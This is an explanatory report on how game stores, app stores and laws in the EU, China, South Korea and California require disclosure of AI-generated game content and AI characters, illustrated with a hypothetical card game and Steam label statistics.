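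According to 80 Level's *Epic Games Addresses AI-Generated Content Plaguing Fab*, Epic apologised for the state of the marketplace and removed the user at the centre of the complaints. It promised to require sellers to answer a question about AI when they publish a product, improve its reporting form, consider daily upload limits, and introduce automated tools to detect untagged AI assets. If the detection tools work, Epic will depend less on sellers' honesty than itch.io does. The tools may flag human work by mistake, and Epic's announcement gives no error rate.

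A second tag on Fab, "NoAI", forbids buyers to use an asset for generative AI data collection, according to Epic Games' *Licenses and Pricing in Fab*. It does not mean that the asset is free of AI content. On itch.io, "No AI" is a statement about how the seller made the product, so a developer who shops on both sites could mistake Fab's licence condition for a promise about an asset's origin.

Unity, whose game engine competes with Epic's, also lets people sell AI-generated assets. Unity's *Can I publish and sell content generated with AI on the Asset Store* requires sellers to disclose such content in the product listing. The content must not copy other people's work, and it must have real value to users and be free of anatomical errors. Staff check each submission and return it if they find problems, according to Unity's *Asset Store Submission Guidelines*, updated on 20 May 2026.

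Buyers on Unity's store have to read each listing to check for AI use, much as Steam's customers do. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is there an option to filter out AI assets*, the store had no filter to hide AI assets, but Unity was discussing one internally.

All three marketplaces require sellers to tell developers about AI content, even when the developers don't have to tell the people who buy the finished game. For example, a developer who buys a model tagged as AI content on Fab has to disclose it when selling the game on Steam, but doesn't have to when selling it in Epic's store.

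### One game in two stores, and the consoles

The Steam page for the shooter *Arc Raiders* carries an AI notice, which GamesRadar quotes, while Epic's store displays none by default. This difference comes from the stores' policies, so the missing notice on Epic is not evidence that the developer used less AI in that version.

*Arc Raiders* is also on PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X/S. Console makers share much of their developer documentation only with studios that have signed a confidentiality agreement, so Sony, Microsoft or Nintendo could have a rule on AI without publishing it. A console store page without an AI notice doesn't show that there is no rule, because the console maker could collect the information without showing it to players.

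In the table, "unconfirmed" means the store may or may not have a rule. It applies to the consoles, the PC store GOG, and Roblox, a platform where users build and play one another's games.

| Store | What the seller must declare | What buyers see | Can buyers filter by it? | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| itch.io, games | AI graphics, sound, text or code; requested but not compulsory | Answer in the information box, if given | Yes, but "No AI" also hides unanswered games | Rule from November 2024; guidelines undated |
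| itch.io, assets | The same four categories; compulsory | The same | Yes | Rule from November 2024; guidelines undated |
| Epic Games Store | No public requirement confirmed | No label for AI used in development; some pages explain live AI | No label to filter by | Late 2025; question pages undated |
| Fab | Assets with a material AI-generated portion | "CreatedWithAI" tag | Unconfirmed | Penalties updated March 2026; tag rule undated |
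| Unity Asset Store | All AI-generated content | Statement in the listing | No, according to a forum reply | Guidelines updated May 2026; AI rule and reply undated |
| GOG and Roblox | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| Xbox, PlayStation and Nintendo | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |

On itch.io, the studio behind the invented card game *Ferryman's Hand* would select graphics for its card art, code for its AI assistant's work, and text and dialogue for the German and Japanese translations and the ferryman's live replies. Buyers could not learn from these tags that one character depends on an online service, so the studio would have to explain that in the description. If it left the field blank, it would face no penalty, but the game would drop out of "No AI" searches.

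The game's Epic Games Store page might describe the ferryman in its answers about AI during play but leave out the cards, translations and code. Someone considering a console version could first check the game's Steam notice, which should mention the cards. The cards would probably be the same in both versions.

If the studio also sold its artwork to other developers, it would have to tag the cards on Fab and disclose them in the listing on Unity's store. An illustrator painted the town backgrounds to replace AI-generated placeholders. If the illustrator started from a blank canvas, the backgrounds need no label. If the illustrator used the AI pictures as a reference, the backgrounds raise the same question as enderSFD's sword. If the illustrator painted over the AI pictures, itch.io requires a tag, because its rule covers AI-generated assets "even if modified afterwards".

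## Apple's App Store and Google Play

Apple's App Store and Google Play have no equivalent of itch.io's tags for finished pictures, sound or text made with AI. Outside countries such as China, where the law gives app stores duties of their own, a developer can sell a game illustrated entirely by an image generator, or a meditation app with a synthetic narrator, without telling the store or the buyer about the AI. Both companies' AI rules deal with what an AI feature does while someone is using the app, chiefly where it sends the user's data and whether it produces harmful material.

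### Finished content on the App Store

Apple's staff review every app against the *App Review Guidelines* before it goes on sale. The April 2026 edition did not require developers to label art, sound or text made with AI. Apple's revisions in June and October did not add this requirement.

Apple's guideline that customers "should know what they're getting when they download or buy your app" does not require developers to disclose AI use. It applies to the description, screenshots and preview videos, which must reflect the app's core experience. A studio that includes its game's AI-generated cards in the screenshots has complied, because buyers can see what the game looks like, even if they can't tell how the studio made it. Advertising the cards as hand-painted would be riskier, since Apple can remove an app and close the developer's account for misleading marketing.

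Apple also tells developers to include only content they created or have a licence to use. If the content comes from another company's service, that service's terms must permit the use, and Apple can ask for proof. For AI-generated cards, the relevant terms are probably the image generator's. Valve's reviewers went much further in 2023, when they wanted developers to own the rights to the generator's training data. An Apple reviewer who asked for proof might learn which generator the studio used, but the buyer would not.

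Two of Apple's changes in 2026 are not rules on AI-made content, though they could be mistaken for them. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) describes the first, a June rewrite of the rule against spam. Apple now warns developers against "opportunistically creating variants" of popular apps, and it accepts new flashlight, wallpaper and simple timer apps only if they are meaningfully different or better. This may exclude many apps built quickly with AI, but Apple judges an app's originality, not how the developer made it. Apple is willing to refuse some low-effort products, whereas Valve prefers to keep them out of customers' recommendations.

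The second is an October guideline on "creative assets", Apple's term for the new images and videos in product page headers and search results. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* that the guideline keeps sale prices out of those images. It does not address AI art.

### Personal data and third-party AI

Apple's most direct requirement to tell users about AI is in its privacy rules. Guideline 5.1.2(i), which Apple revised in November 2025, requires developers to clearly disclose where an app will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. The rule applies whether the AI company trains on the data or only uses it to answer a request, so it is broader than PPC Land's description of the change as one of the first major platform policies on AI training data.

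In *Guidelines 5.1.1(i) Help Needed*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer posted a rejection message from App Review that lists the requirements. The app must explain what data it will send and who will receive it, then get permission before sending anything. The privacy policy must also identify what data the app collects and how the developer uses it. A language course that sends recordings of a student's speech to an outside AI company would therefore have to name the company and get consent before sending the first recording.

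Users usually see this notice inside the app, after they have paid for it if it is a paid app. The product page links to the privacy policy, so a careful buyer could check there first, but few people read a privacy policy to find out whether AI generates a game character's dialogue.

The notice also depends on where the data goes. If a game runs its language model on the phone, no third party receives the player's words, and guideline 5.1.2(i) doesn't require the developer to mention AI. A developer who runs a model on its own servers still needs consent to collect personal data but has no third-party AI to name. One game may therefore have to tell players about its AI while another with similar AI characters does not.

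Players can refuse permission. Apple does not allow developers to make paid features depend on consent to data collection, and it wants them to offer alternatives where possible. A chatbot can't reply without receiving the player's messages, so a studio might give players who refuse a set of prewritten lines instead. Consent is not enough in the store's Kids Category, where apps may not send personally identifiable information or device information to third parties at all.

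Apple does enforce this rule. The developer in the first thread had resubmitted the app about a dozen times, by their own estimate. In a second thread, *iOS App Review*, a developer whose AI feature was an optional paid extra complained of the same rejection despite repeated improvements. These self-reported cases show that reviewers look for AI data sharing, but not how often reviewers miss it.

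Apple and Google also show a summary of each app's data practices on its store page, which Apple calls a privacy label and Google calls the data safety section. Developers fill in both themselves, listing the types of data they collect and what they use them for. As of 2025 neither summary had a separate entry for AI, so buyers could learn that a game collects messages to make the app work, but not whether a language model processes them.

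### Chatbots and content that users generate

Apple's guideline 1.2 covers apps whose users contribute content. In April 2026 it did not mention AI, so a developer could have argued that it did not apply to a picture generator whose users kept the results private. The 16 October version covers apps that let users "create, generate, upload, share, or otherwise contribute content" and explicitly includes AI content creation apps. Rijo (2026) quotes the new text and its required safeguards in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*. Developers must filter objectionable material, let users report it, respond promptly, be able to block abusive users, and publish contact details.

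Apple made the change mainly because of nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people who did not agree to them. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), citing 9to5Mac, recounts the year's disputes. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, and reported that the store's search suggestions and ads led users to them. San Francisco officials asked Apple to remove eight apps. Apple also warned xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that it would remove the chatbot Grok if xAI kept allowing such images, and approved an update only after xAI added safeguards.

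Rijo points out that Apple's announcement is stricter than the guideline. The announcement says apps must "proactively prevent and remove" this imagery, including when AI generated it. The guideline lists the imagery among the problems user content can cause and requires the general safeguards. It also says that developers who lack appropriate safeguards, or fail to fix violations after notice, may be violating Apple's code of conduct. A developer whose filter missed one image, and who deleted it when told, would probably be safe under the guideline but less clearly so under the announcement.

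Guideline 4.7 applies to chatbots, mini games and other software that an app offers but that isn't included in its download. Developers must provide similar filtering, reporting and blocking. They must also identify anything that exceeds the app's age rating and restrict younger users' access to it, based on verified or declared age.

These guidelines give users a way to complain about AI output, but they do not require the developer to disclose that AI produced it. A developer can comply by putting a plain "report" button under each message.

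### AI in the age rating

Apple calculates an app's age rating from a questionnaire in which developers answer questions about sensitive content and certain features, including AI. According to Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games*, the rating appears on the product page, where buyers can see it before they download the app.

When Apple expanded the questionnaire in 2025, it told developers by email that they must consider all features, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", when estimating how often sensitive content appears. 9to5Mac reported that developers who had not answered the new questions by 31 January 2026 could not update their apps after that date.

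Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* gives apps with infrequent profanity a rating of 9+ and those with frequent profanity 13+. A developer can count the swear words in a written script, but it is hard to estimate how often an AI character will swear, because that depends on the model, the developer's filters and what players type. To report the frequency honestly, a developer would have to test the character with players who want to make it swear.

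Apple's definitions contain no general question about AI. The closest is a descriptor, "Dating and Relationships", which Apple added to the questionnaire on 16 November 2026. It covers dating features between real people and any virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated", so Apple treats AI-generated romance the same as romance written by a person. Apps with such features get a minimum rating of 18+. Developers must declare whether they have them when they next update an app, and by 12 January 2027 at the latest, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

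This makes sense for parents, who care what a character might say to their child. But the rating doesn't show whether a game uses AI, since swearing by a chatbot and swearing in a script can both lead to a 13+ rating.

### Google Play's policy

Google announced Google Play's first separate policy on generative AI in October 2023 (9to5Google, *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive*, 2023). The policy's core wording barely changed between May 2024 and April 2026.

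Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy defines the term as content that generative AI models create "based on user prompts". Its examples are pictures or video generated from text, images or speech, and chatbots, if talking to the chatbot is a central feature of the app. Techjaja reported in 2023 that the policy also covered apps that use AI to create voice recordings or videos of real people.

Google's policy itself has no list of exempt apps, but its definition of "AI-generated content" excludes a great deal because it covers only content that an app's users prompted. If a developer used AI to draw every card in a game, the cards would fall outside the definition. Steam's notice uses nearly the same phrase, "AI Generated Content", and covers those cards, so a developer who moves a game from one store to the other could easily misread the term.

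Developers of apps covered by the policy have two main duties. They must prevent the AI from producing content that Google bans across the store, such as material that facilitates child abuse or enables deception. They must also let users report offensive output to them without leaving the app. Google says developers should use these reports to improve their filters and moderation, and its developer guidance calls this feedback especially important for apps with generative AI features (Google, 2024). Like Apple, Google does not require developers to tell users that content came from AI.

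Google's separate rules on deceptive behaviour came closer to requiring a label. As of 2025, an app that altered photos, audio or video had to disclose the change or watermark the result if an average person might not notice the alteration. This rule is aimed at tools such as face-swapping apps, whose output people might mistake for a real recording. A studio's AI-generated picture of a fictional character does not deceive people in this way.

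Google may also have adopted a privacy rule like Apple's, which would mean Android users now learn when an app sends their personal data to an outside AI company. *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a guide by the software-testing company QAwerk, says Google added a "matching obligation" for Android in July 2026. Google's own policy text would be stronger evidence, since QAwerk has a commercial interest in developers' worries about compliance.

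### *Ferryman's Hand* on a phone

Suppose the two-person studio behind the hypothetical card game releases it on both the App Store and Google Play. The table compares what each store's AI rules require the studio to tell players.

| Part of the game | Steam | App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI card art | Notice on the store page | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI translation into German and Japanese | Notice on the store page | Nothing | Nothing |
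| Code from an AI assistant | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI town backgrounds, replaced before launch | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The ferryman's live replies | Notice on the store page | Consent request in the game, if it sends personal data to an outside AI company | Possibly a similar request since July 2026; no notice that the replies are AI-generated |

The difference is clearest in the cards and translations. A Japanese buyer can read on Steam that AI translated the text, but on a phone has to work it out from the text itself. Apple could object if the studio left in one of the placeholder backgrounds, but only because it wants developers to remove temporary content before they submit an app. The same rule applies to placeholders drawn by the studio's own artist.

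The ferryman takes more work on phones than on Steam. On the App Store, the studio must work out whether players' questions contain personal data. Players might type their names or describe a family quarrel, and App Review has rejected apps that only "appear" to share such data, so the safe choice is a consent screen that names the model's provider. The studio must also account for the ferryman in the age rating. If players can coax him into a romance, the game may need an 18+ rating, so a filter that keeps him to cards and river crossings would affect who can buy it. Guideline 4.7 probably applies too, because the model runs outside the downloaded game, and it would require a filter and a report button.

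Google's policy is harder to apply to the ferryman. His replies are generated in response to what players type, which fits the policy's general definition, but he is one character in a card game and may not be a "central feature". A studio that has already built a report button for Apple would be sensible to keep it in the Android version.

Valve's AI rules don't require a similar consent screen, and the only report button they require is one that Steam supplies for illegal material. Phone users therefore get more protection while they talk to an AI character, but Steam customers get more information before they buy the game. The phone stores' privacy rules protect people whose words leave the phone, and their rules on harmful output protect users and the people they might target. Neither kind of rule helps someone who objects to AI art because of how companies trained the generators. That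 person needs to know how the studio made the product, which neither phone store requires the studio to disclose.

### Apps that conceal what their AI does

In the largest investigation of AI apps that break the phone stores' rules, Matt Burgess of *WIRED* found a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*). Many posed as everyday services such as language lessons or AI workout coaches, but under certain conditions they loaded a hidden web page where users could turn photographs of people into explicit images and videos, including scenes of rape.

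The researcher Bouchaud analyzed the code of the apps and their websites to find out how they switched between a harmless version and an explicit one. When someone installs one of the apps, it sends a server details such as the user's location, language and a unique identifier. The server then selects which version to show. The full set of triggers was unclear, but one seemed to be installing the app after clicking an ad for it on Meta's platforms. A reviewer at Apple or Google who installed the app directly from the store would probably have seen only the harmless version.

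The network appears to have published such apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week, and users could pay through Apple's and Google's payment systems. The figure of 400 combines websites with apps, so it isn't a count of the apps in either store. It also can't be used to calculate a rate of violations, because Burgess traced one network rather than sampling AI apps at random.

Apple already prohibited pornography and hidden features. In October 2026 it moved the ban on hidden features into a separate guideline, 2.5.19, which explicitly bars developers from changing what an app does after approval. Apple said that in the previous year it had stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These totals cover every kind of violation, and Apple did not say how many involved AI.

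Tsai, a blogger who writes about Apple software, finds it telling that Apple responded to violations of its existing rules by strengthening the rules. He argues that App Review cannot defend against an app that changes after approval. The WIRED findings support him, at least for a developer who controls the server, because the server can send users something different after Apple has examined the app.

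This weakness matters less for ordinary AI art, because the art is usually in the file that reviewers receive. Even so, Apple's and Google's reviewers would be no more able than Valve's to tell whether a person or an AI had drawn it.

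## What the law requires of developers and stores

The law mostly does not require a studio to tell buyers that it made a game's artwork with an image generator, and neither do Apple and Google. Legislators have worried mainly about people mistaking a chatbot for a human or a fabricated recording for a real one, so their rules are more likely to cover a talking character than background art. Many of the duties also fall on the companies that make AI tools, not on the studios that use them.

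### Who has to comply with the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, deals with transparency and has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the article most fully. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the Act.

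Article 50 gives some duties to "providers" and others to "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally and decides what to use it for. The company behind an image generator is a provider, and a studio that makes card art with it is a deployer. A studio can also be a provider if its game contains an AI system. Studios based outside the EU have the same duties if they sell in the EU.

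Stores that only distribute other people's products are neither providers nor deployers. The Commission "strongly" encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to. Steam's AI notice is therefore Valve's own rule, not an EU requirement, as Wyciślak-Swoboda (2026) explains to Polish players in *Bot AI może już nie udawać twojego kumpla z drużyny*.

### Characters that talk back

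Under Article 50(1), the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they are told they are dealing with AI. Wyciślak-Swoboda writes that for games this duty formally falls on the supplier of the language model, though in practice the studio and publisher will share it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty seems more likely to fall on the studio. Article 50 covers AI systems, not the models inside them, and a company that offers a chatbot under its own name is the chatbot's provider. A studio that builds a character on someone else's model and sells it as part of its own game seems to fit that description.

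Providers do not have to give notice when the AI is obvious. The Commission reads this exception as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. One of its examples is an AI character in a single-player game, if every player, including vulnerable ones, would recognise the AI and the game makes clear that no other person can take part.

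In multiplayer games, a player might mistake a bot for a human teammate. The audience's age also matters. Ewa Lejman, a lawyer who advises games companies, said in Wyciślak-Swoboda's article for the Polish magazine CD-Action that a character might need a notice in a game for children or teenagers but not in a role-playing game for adults. Epic's talking Darth Vader in *Fortnite* is a difficult case because few people would think a human was answering them, but the game is multiplayer and children play it, so Epic could not rely on the Commission's single-player example.

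Where the duty applies, the player must get the notice by the first interaction. The European Commission says a single prominent message before the conversation is usually enough, although AI companions and systems used by children may need to repeat it. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. The Commission rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions or documentation, as well as technical statements such as "this system uses LLMs". A notice on a game's Steam page would probably not be enough by itself, because someone may start the game months after reading it or play a copy that a parent bought.

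### Marks inside the files

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The requirement covers images, audio, video and text. Players will not see this marking on the screen.

The Act leaves the choice of technique open, and *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out methods that companies can adopt. For most images, audio and video, providers who sign the code add signed metadata and a watermark, which is harder to separate from the content than metadata is. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.

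Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge. A player who suspected that a card illustration was AI-generated could submit a screenshot, but a negative result would not prove that a person drew it. The studio might have used another company's generator, or editing might have damaged the watermark.

The guidelines exclude much of what goes into a game from the marking duty:

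- source code, including comments that form part of it
- single words, interface labels and icon-sized graphics
- 3D meshes, the geometric shapes underneath a model's surface
- intermediate material that stays within a game's production process
- AI translations of text, which the Commission treats as a minor alteration

Live-generated content may also be exempt if it disappears immediately, marking it is not technically feasible, and players know that AI generates it. A studio that relies on this exemption therefore has to make players aware of the AI, even if Article 50(1) would not require a notice because the game is obviously single-player. A studio that saves players' conversations with the AI could lose the exemption, which covers only content that nobody records or stores.

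Wyciślak-Swoboda expects the marks to make AI content in games easier to find. This is plausible for new artwork, but the Act does not require a studio to preserve a generator's marks when it imports a picture into its game. Providers who sign the code must prohibit customers from deliberately removing metadata, although the code allows some legitimate processing. It is unclear whether a studio breaks that prohibition if its game engine drops metadata while converting a file. Providers do not have to mark anything they generated before 2 August 2026, which excludes much of the art in games already in production by then.

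### Deepfakes, fiction and advertisements

Article 50(4) of the Act is the provision that applies most directly to studios as users of AI. It says deployers must disclose deepfakes visibly or audibly. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an existing person, object, place or event, and that someone could mistake for genuine.

The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include people and places that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic but invented shopkeeper might meet this requirement. The content must also be capable of misleading its audience, and people do not expect a fantasy game to document real life. The guidelines therefore exclude AI-generated fictitious forests and castles in video games. They also exclude cloned voices for fictional characters if nobody is deceived about the narrator's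 identity.

AI-generated game images that simulate real people can be deepfakes. They usually fall under a lighter rule for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, which lets the deployer disclose them in a way that does not spoil the work. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues allows a label in an accompanying description, in the credits, beside the image or on the packaging of a physical copy. People must still see the label by the time they first see the deepfake. This is hard to reconcile with the code's mention of end credits, so a studio would be safer putting the label at the start.

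A football game with AI-generated likenesses of real players might therefore carry a label on its store page. This is the closest Article 50 comes to requiring a notice like Steam's, but the label would cover only the likenesses. The studio could also disclose AI-made music or stadium textures there, though the deepfake rule would not normally require it.

Advertisements get less leeway. The Commission counts an AI-generated product picture as a deepfake if it could mislead people about how the product really looks. AI-made "gameplay" that looks much better than the actual game would probably qualify. Under the guidelines, the lighter rule also doesn't apply when a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product in a video devoted to its functions, so a video advertising a mobile game this way would need a full label. A studio that merely commissioned the advertisement and left all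 decisions about AI to an agency would not be the deployer.

Article 50(4) also covers AI-generated text, but only text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The Commission exempts fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions, so a game's dialogue and store description would normally be exempt too.

### What the code and the simplification package changed

Six independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and the code creates no new duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have since judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Authorities will check whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means and may face more requests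 for information. The code is more useful to the maker of an image generator than to a studio whose game contains no deepfakes.

The EU's simplification package, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable shortly before Article 50 began to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The largest delay was to the rules for high-risk AI systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the package moved those rules to 2 December 2027 and made only one narrow exception to Article 50's transparency requirements.

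That exception gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms both dates. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes the exception so loosely that a studio might think it also postponed deepfake labels, but the later guidelines limit it to marking. A talking character released in 2025 therefore needed any required notice from August, even if its provider could wait until December to mark its output.

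Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, so a studio with a turnover of €100,000 would face a maximum fine of €3,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority.

### China, South Korea and California

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give app stores their own legal duty and require AI services to add visible labels where their output could confuse people. A visible label may be text, a sound or a graphic, and a virtual scene needs one on its opening screen. Services must also embed a label in the file's metadata that records that the content is AI-generated, who provided the service and a reference number for the content. Users who publish AI content online must declare it.

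In China, an app store must ask the developer during review whether an app offers AI generation services. If it does, the store must check the developer's material on labelling. This check is more likely to apply to a game with a live chatbot than to one with finished AI art, because the question is about what the app can generate for its users. The measures do not require the store to publish the developer's answer on the product page.

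South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A business that offers a product or service based on generative AI must notify users in advance and label the output as AI-generated. It must also clearly disclose realistic synthetic sound, images and video, but in artistic works it may do so in a way that does not interfere with enjoyment. Government guidance distinguishes businesses that offer AI to users from those that only use it as a tool to make content. A studio whose game has a live AI character therefore has a disclosure duty that a studio using AI only to make illustrations probably does not. The guidance also allows flexible notices for output that stays inside a service such as a game. The Act allows fines of up to 30 million won, but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

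California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies that produce generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. They must offer a free detection tool, put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and let users add a visible one. Legislators delayed the Act's start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. Few game studios make a system that large, and the Act also exempts products that provide only video games or other interactive experiences that users did not generate. A studio's AI-generated card art may contain a hidden disclosure from the generator, but the Act does not require the studio to tell buyers about it.

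A separate California law on companion chatbots requires a notice when a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. It exempts video-game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex. A studio that lets a character discuss any subject may lose that exemption.

| Law | Who must act | What it covers | Who receives the information | Applies from |
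|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chatbots | Provider of the system | Direct interaction with AI, unless obvious | The person interacting | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, marking | Provider of the generator | AI images, audio, video and text, with exceptions | Anyone who uses a detection tool | 2 August 2026; older systems from 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, deepfakes | Deployer | Misleadingly realistic images, audio and video | The audience | 2 August 2026 |
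| China's labelling measures | AI services, people who publish AI content, and app stores | Generated content and generation services | Users, platforms and stores | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses offering AI products or services | Generative AI services and their output | Users | 22 January 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers | AI images, video and audio | Users and anyone who checks a file | 2 August 2026, as amended in 2025 |

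### When silence could mislead a buyer

Consumer law may require disclosure of AI use even where AI law does not. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and the omission is likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying the product.

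The European Commission says the AI functionality of a subscription chatbot, companion app or virtual coach may be an essential characteristic that the seller must disclose before the customer is bound by a contract. This applies even if the AI would be obvious once the customer started using the service. The Commission does not extend the example to AI-made game art.

A buyer could argue that AI art is material because the directive lists a product's method of manufacture among its main characteristics. The studio could reply that the buyer has seen the pictures and that most people would have bought the game anyway. Since the test concerns the average consumer, one player's strong objection would not prove that the AI art is material, and surveys of players' stated concerns are not direct proof of what they would buy. A false claim that an artist had painted the cards by hand would be much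 easier to challenge than saying nothing about AI, though the studio could still dispute whether the claim affected the purchase.

Advertising for the game raises the same issue. If the studio promotes a talking character as a major attraction, a buyer may reasonably need to know that the character requires an online AI service and could stop working. That dependence may matter more to the buyer than the use of AI. Store pages can mention it in one sentence, and there seems to be no good reason to leave it out.

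Regulators have pursued misleading statements about AI, but some of the best-known cases concern exaggerated claims rather than concealed use. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay over its advertising of a "robot lawyer". The case shows that ordinary consumer law can apply to claims about AI, but it does not establish that a game studio must disclose AI illustrations.

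A more specific advertising law took effect in New York in June 2026. Advertisers must conspicuously disclose synthetic performers, meaning AI-generated figures that appear to be human performers but are not recognisable as any real performer. Advertisements for video games are exempt if they use the performer in a way consistent with the game. A trailer showing an AI-generated character from the game can omit the notice, but an advertisement in which an AI-generated "customer" praises the game might need one.

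### What the studio behind *Ferryman's Hand* must disclose

The invented card game's illustrations are probably not deepfakes if they show fictional people in a recognisably drawn style. In the EU, the image generator's provider may have to mark the files, but Article 50 does not require the studio to tell buyers about them. California's rule also applies to the generator's provider if it is large enough. South Korea's guidance would probably treat the studio as a user of a creative tool. The position in China is less certain. The app-store check there concerns generation services, but the studio might still have to declare the pictures when it publishes them online.

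The German and Japanese translations come closest to needing no disclosure. The EU guidelines exempt AI translation from marking, and a fantasy game's text falls outside the disclosure rule for text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Consumer law could still help a buyer if the studio advertised a professional translation and delivered an unreadable one, but the complaint would be about the false promise and the quality.

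None of these AI laws requires the studio to tell players that it used a coding assistant. They also don't require it to disclose the AI-generated town backgrounds it used as placeholders, provided that it never published them and the illustrator's replacements are original. The generator's provider may have marked the placeholder files as AI-generated, but players never receive those files.

The ferryman is different because AI generates his replies during play. In the EU, the studio could argue that he is obviously an AI because the card game is single-player. Putting "The ferryman's replies are generated by AI" above the text box would be safer, particularly if children may play. If translated, the same sentence would help the studio meet South Korea's notice duty and China's requirement for a visible label, although China may also require an embedded label. California's AI Transparency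 Act does not cover his text replies, and the state's chatbot law would probably exempt him if he talks only about cards, disputes and the river.

A buyer may therefore learn about the ferryman from a notice inside the game, after paying for it, and may never get a legally required notice that AI made the cards or translated the text. Steam's rule requires disclosure of all three before purchase.

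## How many games carry a label, and what the labels say

Valve displays developers' AI statements on their games' Steam pages, so outsiders can count and categorize them. The App Store, Google Play and the Epic Games Store do not label AI-made artwork, so outsiders cannot do the same for it there.

### Growth since 2024

The most widely quoted counts come from the independent database SteamDB. The table takes SteamDB's yearly figures from a GamesRadar+ report of 1 December 2026 and its November figures from Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026).

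| Period | Games released | With an AI label | Share | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |
| November 2026 alone | 5,253 | 2,790 | 53% | 2,463 |

Steam added more games in November 2026 than in all of 2016, and over half of the November games had an AI disclosure label. A Reddit user called ploz counted about 63,600 games released since January 2024 and found that the share with a label rose from 1.7% in that month to 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026. 松本 (2026) summarises the results for Japanese readers in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*.

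The number of games released without a label has barely changed from year to year. Developers released only about 1,000 more of them in the first eleven months of 2026 than in all of 2024. Labelled games account for roughly nine-tenths of the growth in releases between those two periods.

### Why the counts for 2025 differ

Published shares for 2025 range from 10.3% to 24%, although everyone is counting the same notice on the same store.

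The lowest figure is from Bazzaz and Cooper, whose list of labelled games was probably incomplete. SteamDB does not permit automated scraping, so they copied the list by hand. They found just over 3,000 labelled games released in 2024 and 2025, whereas SteamDB now shows 6,892. They cite the list as accessed on 31 August 2025. If they copied it then, they missed games released in the last four months of the year and every label that developers added later. They also started from Steam's list of all applications, so any demos or other software left in the total would have lowered the share further.

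Figures that omit adult games may understate the share of games with an AI label. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* puts that share at 20.1% for 2025, two percentage points below SteamDB's figure. Steam shows the pages of adult-only games only to signed-in users, and GaugeDB leaves out 9,368 games because they are adult-only or no longer have a public page. SteamDB lists nearly 1,800 more releases for 2025 than GaugeDB does, and 44% of the extra games have a label, so adult games may use AI more often than others.

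This comparison is only suggestive, because GaugeDB also lists more releases than SteamDB for 2026. The two databases evidently assign some games to different years. Bazzaz and Cooper note that developers can change the release date on a store page, so a game could move from one year's total to another's.

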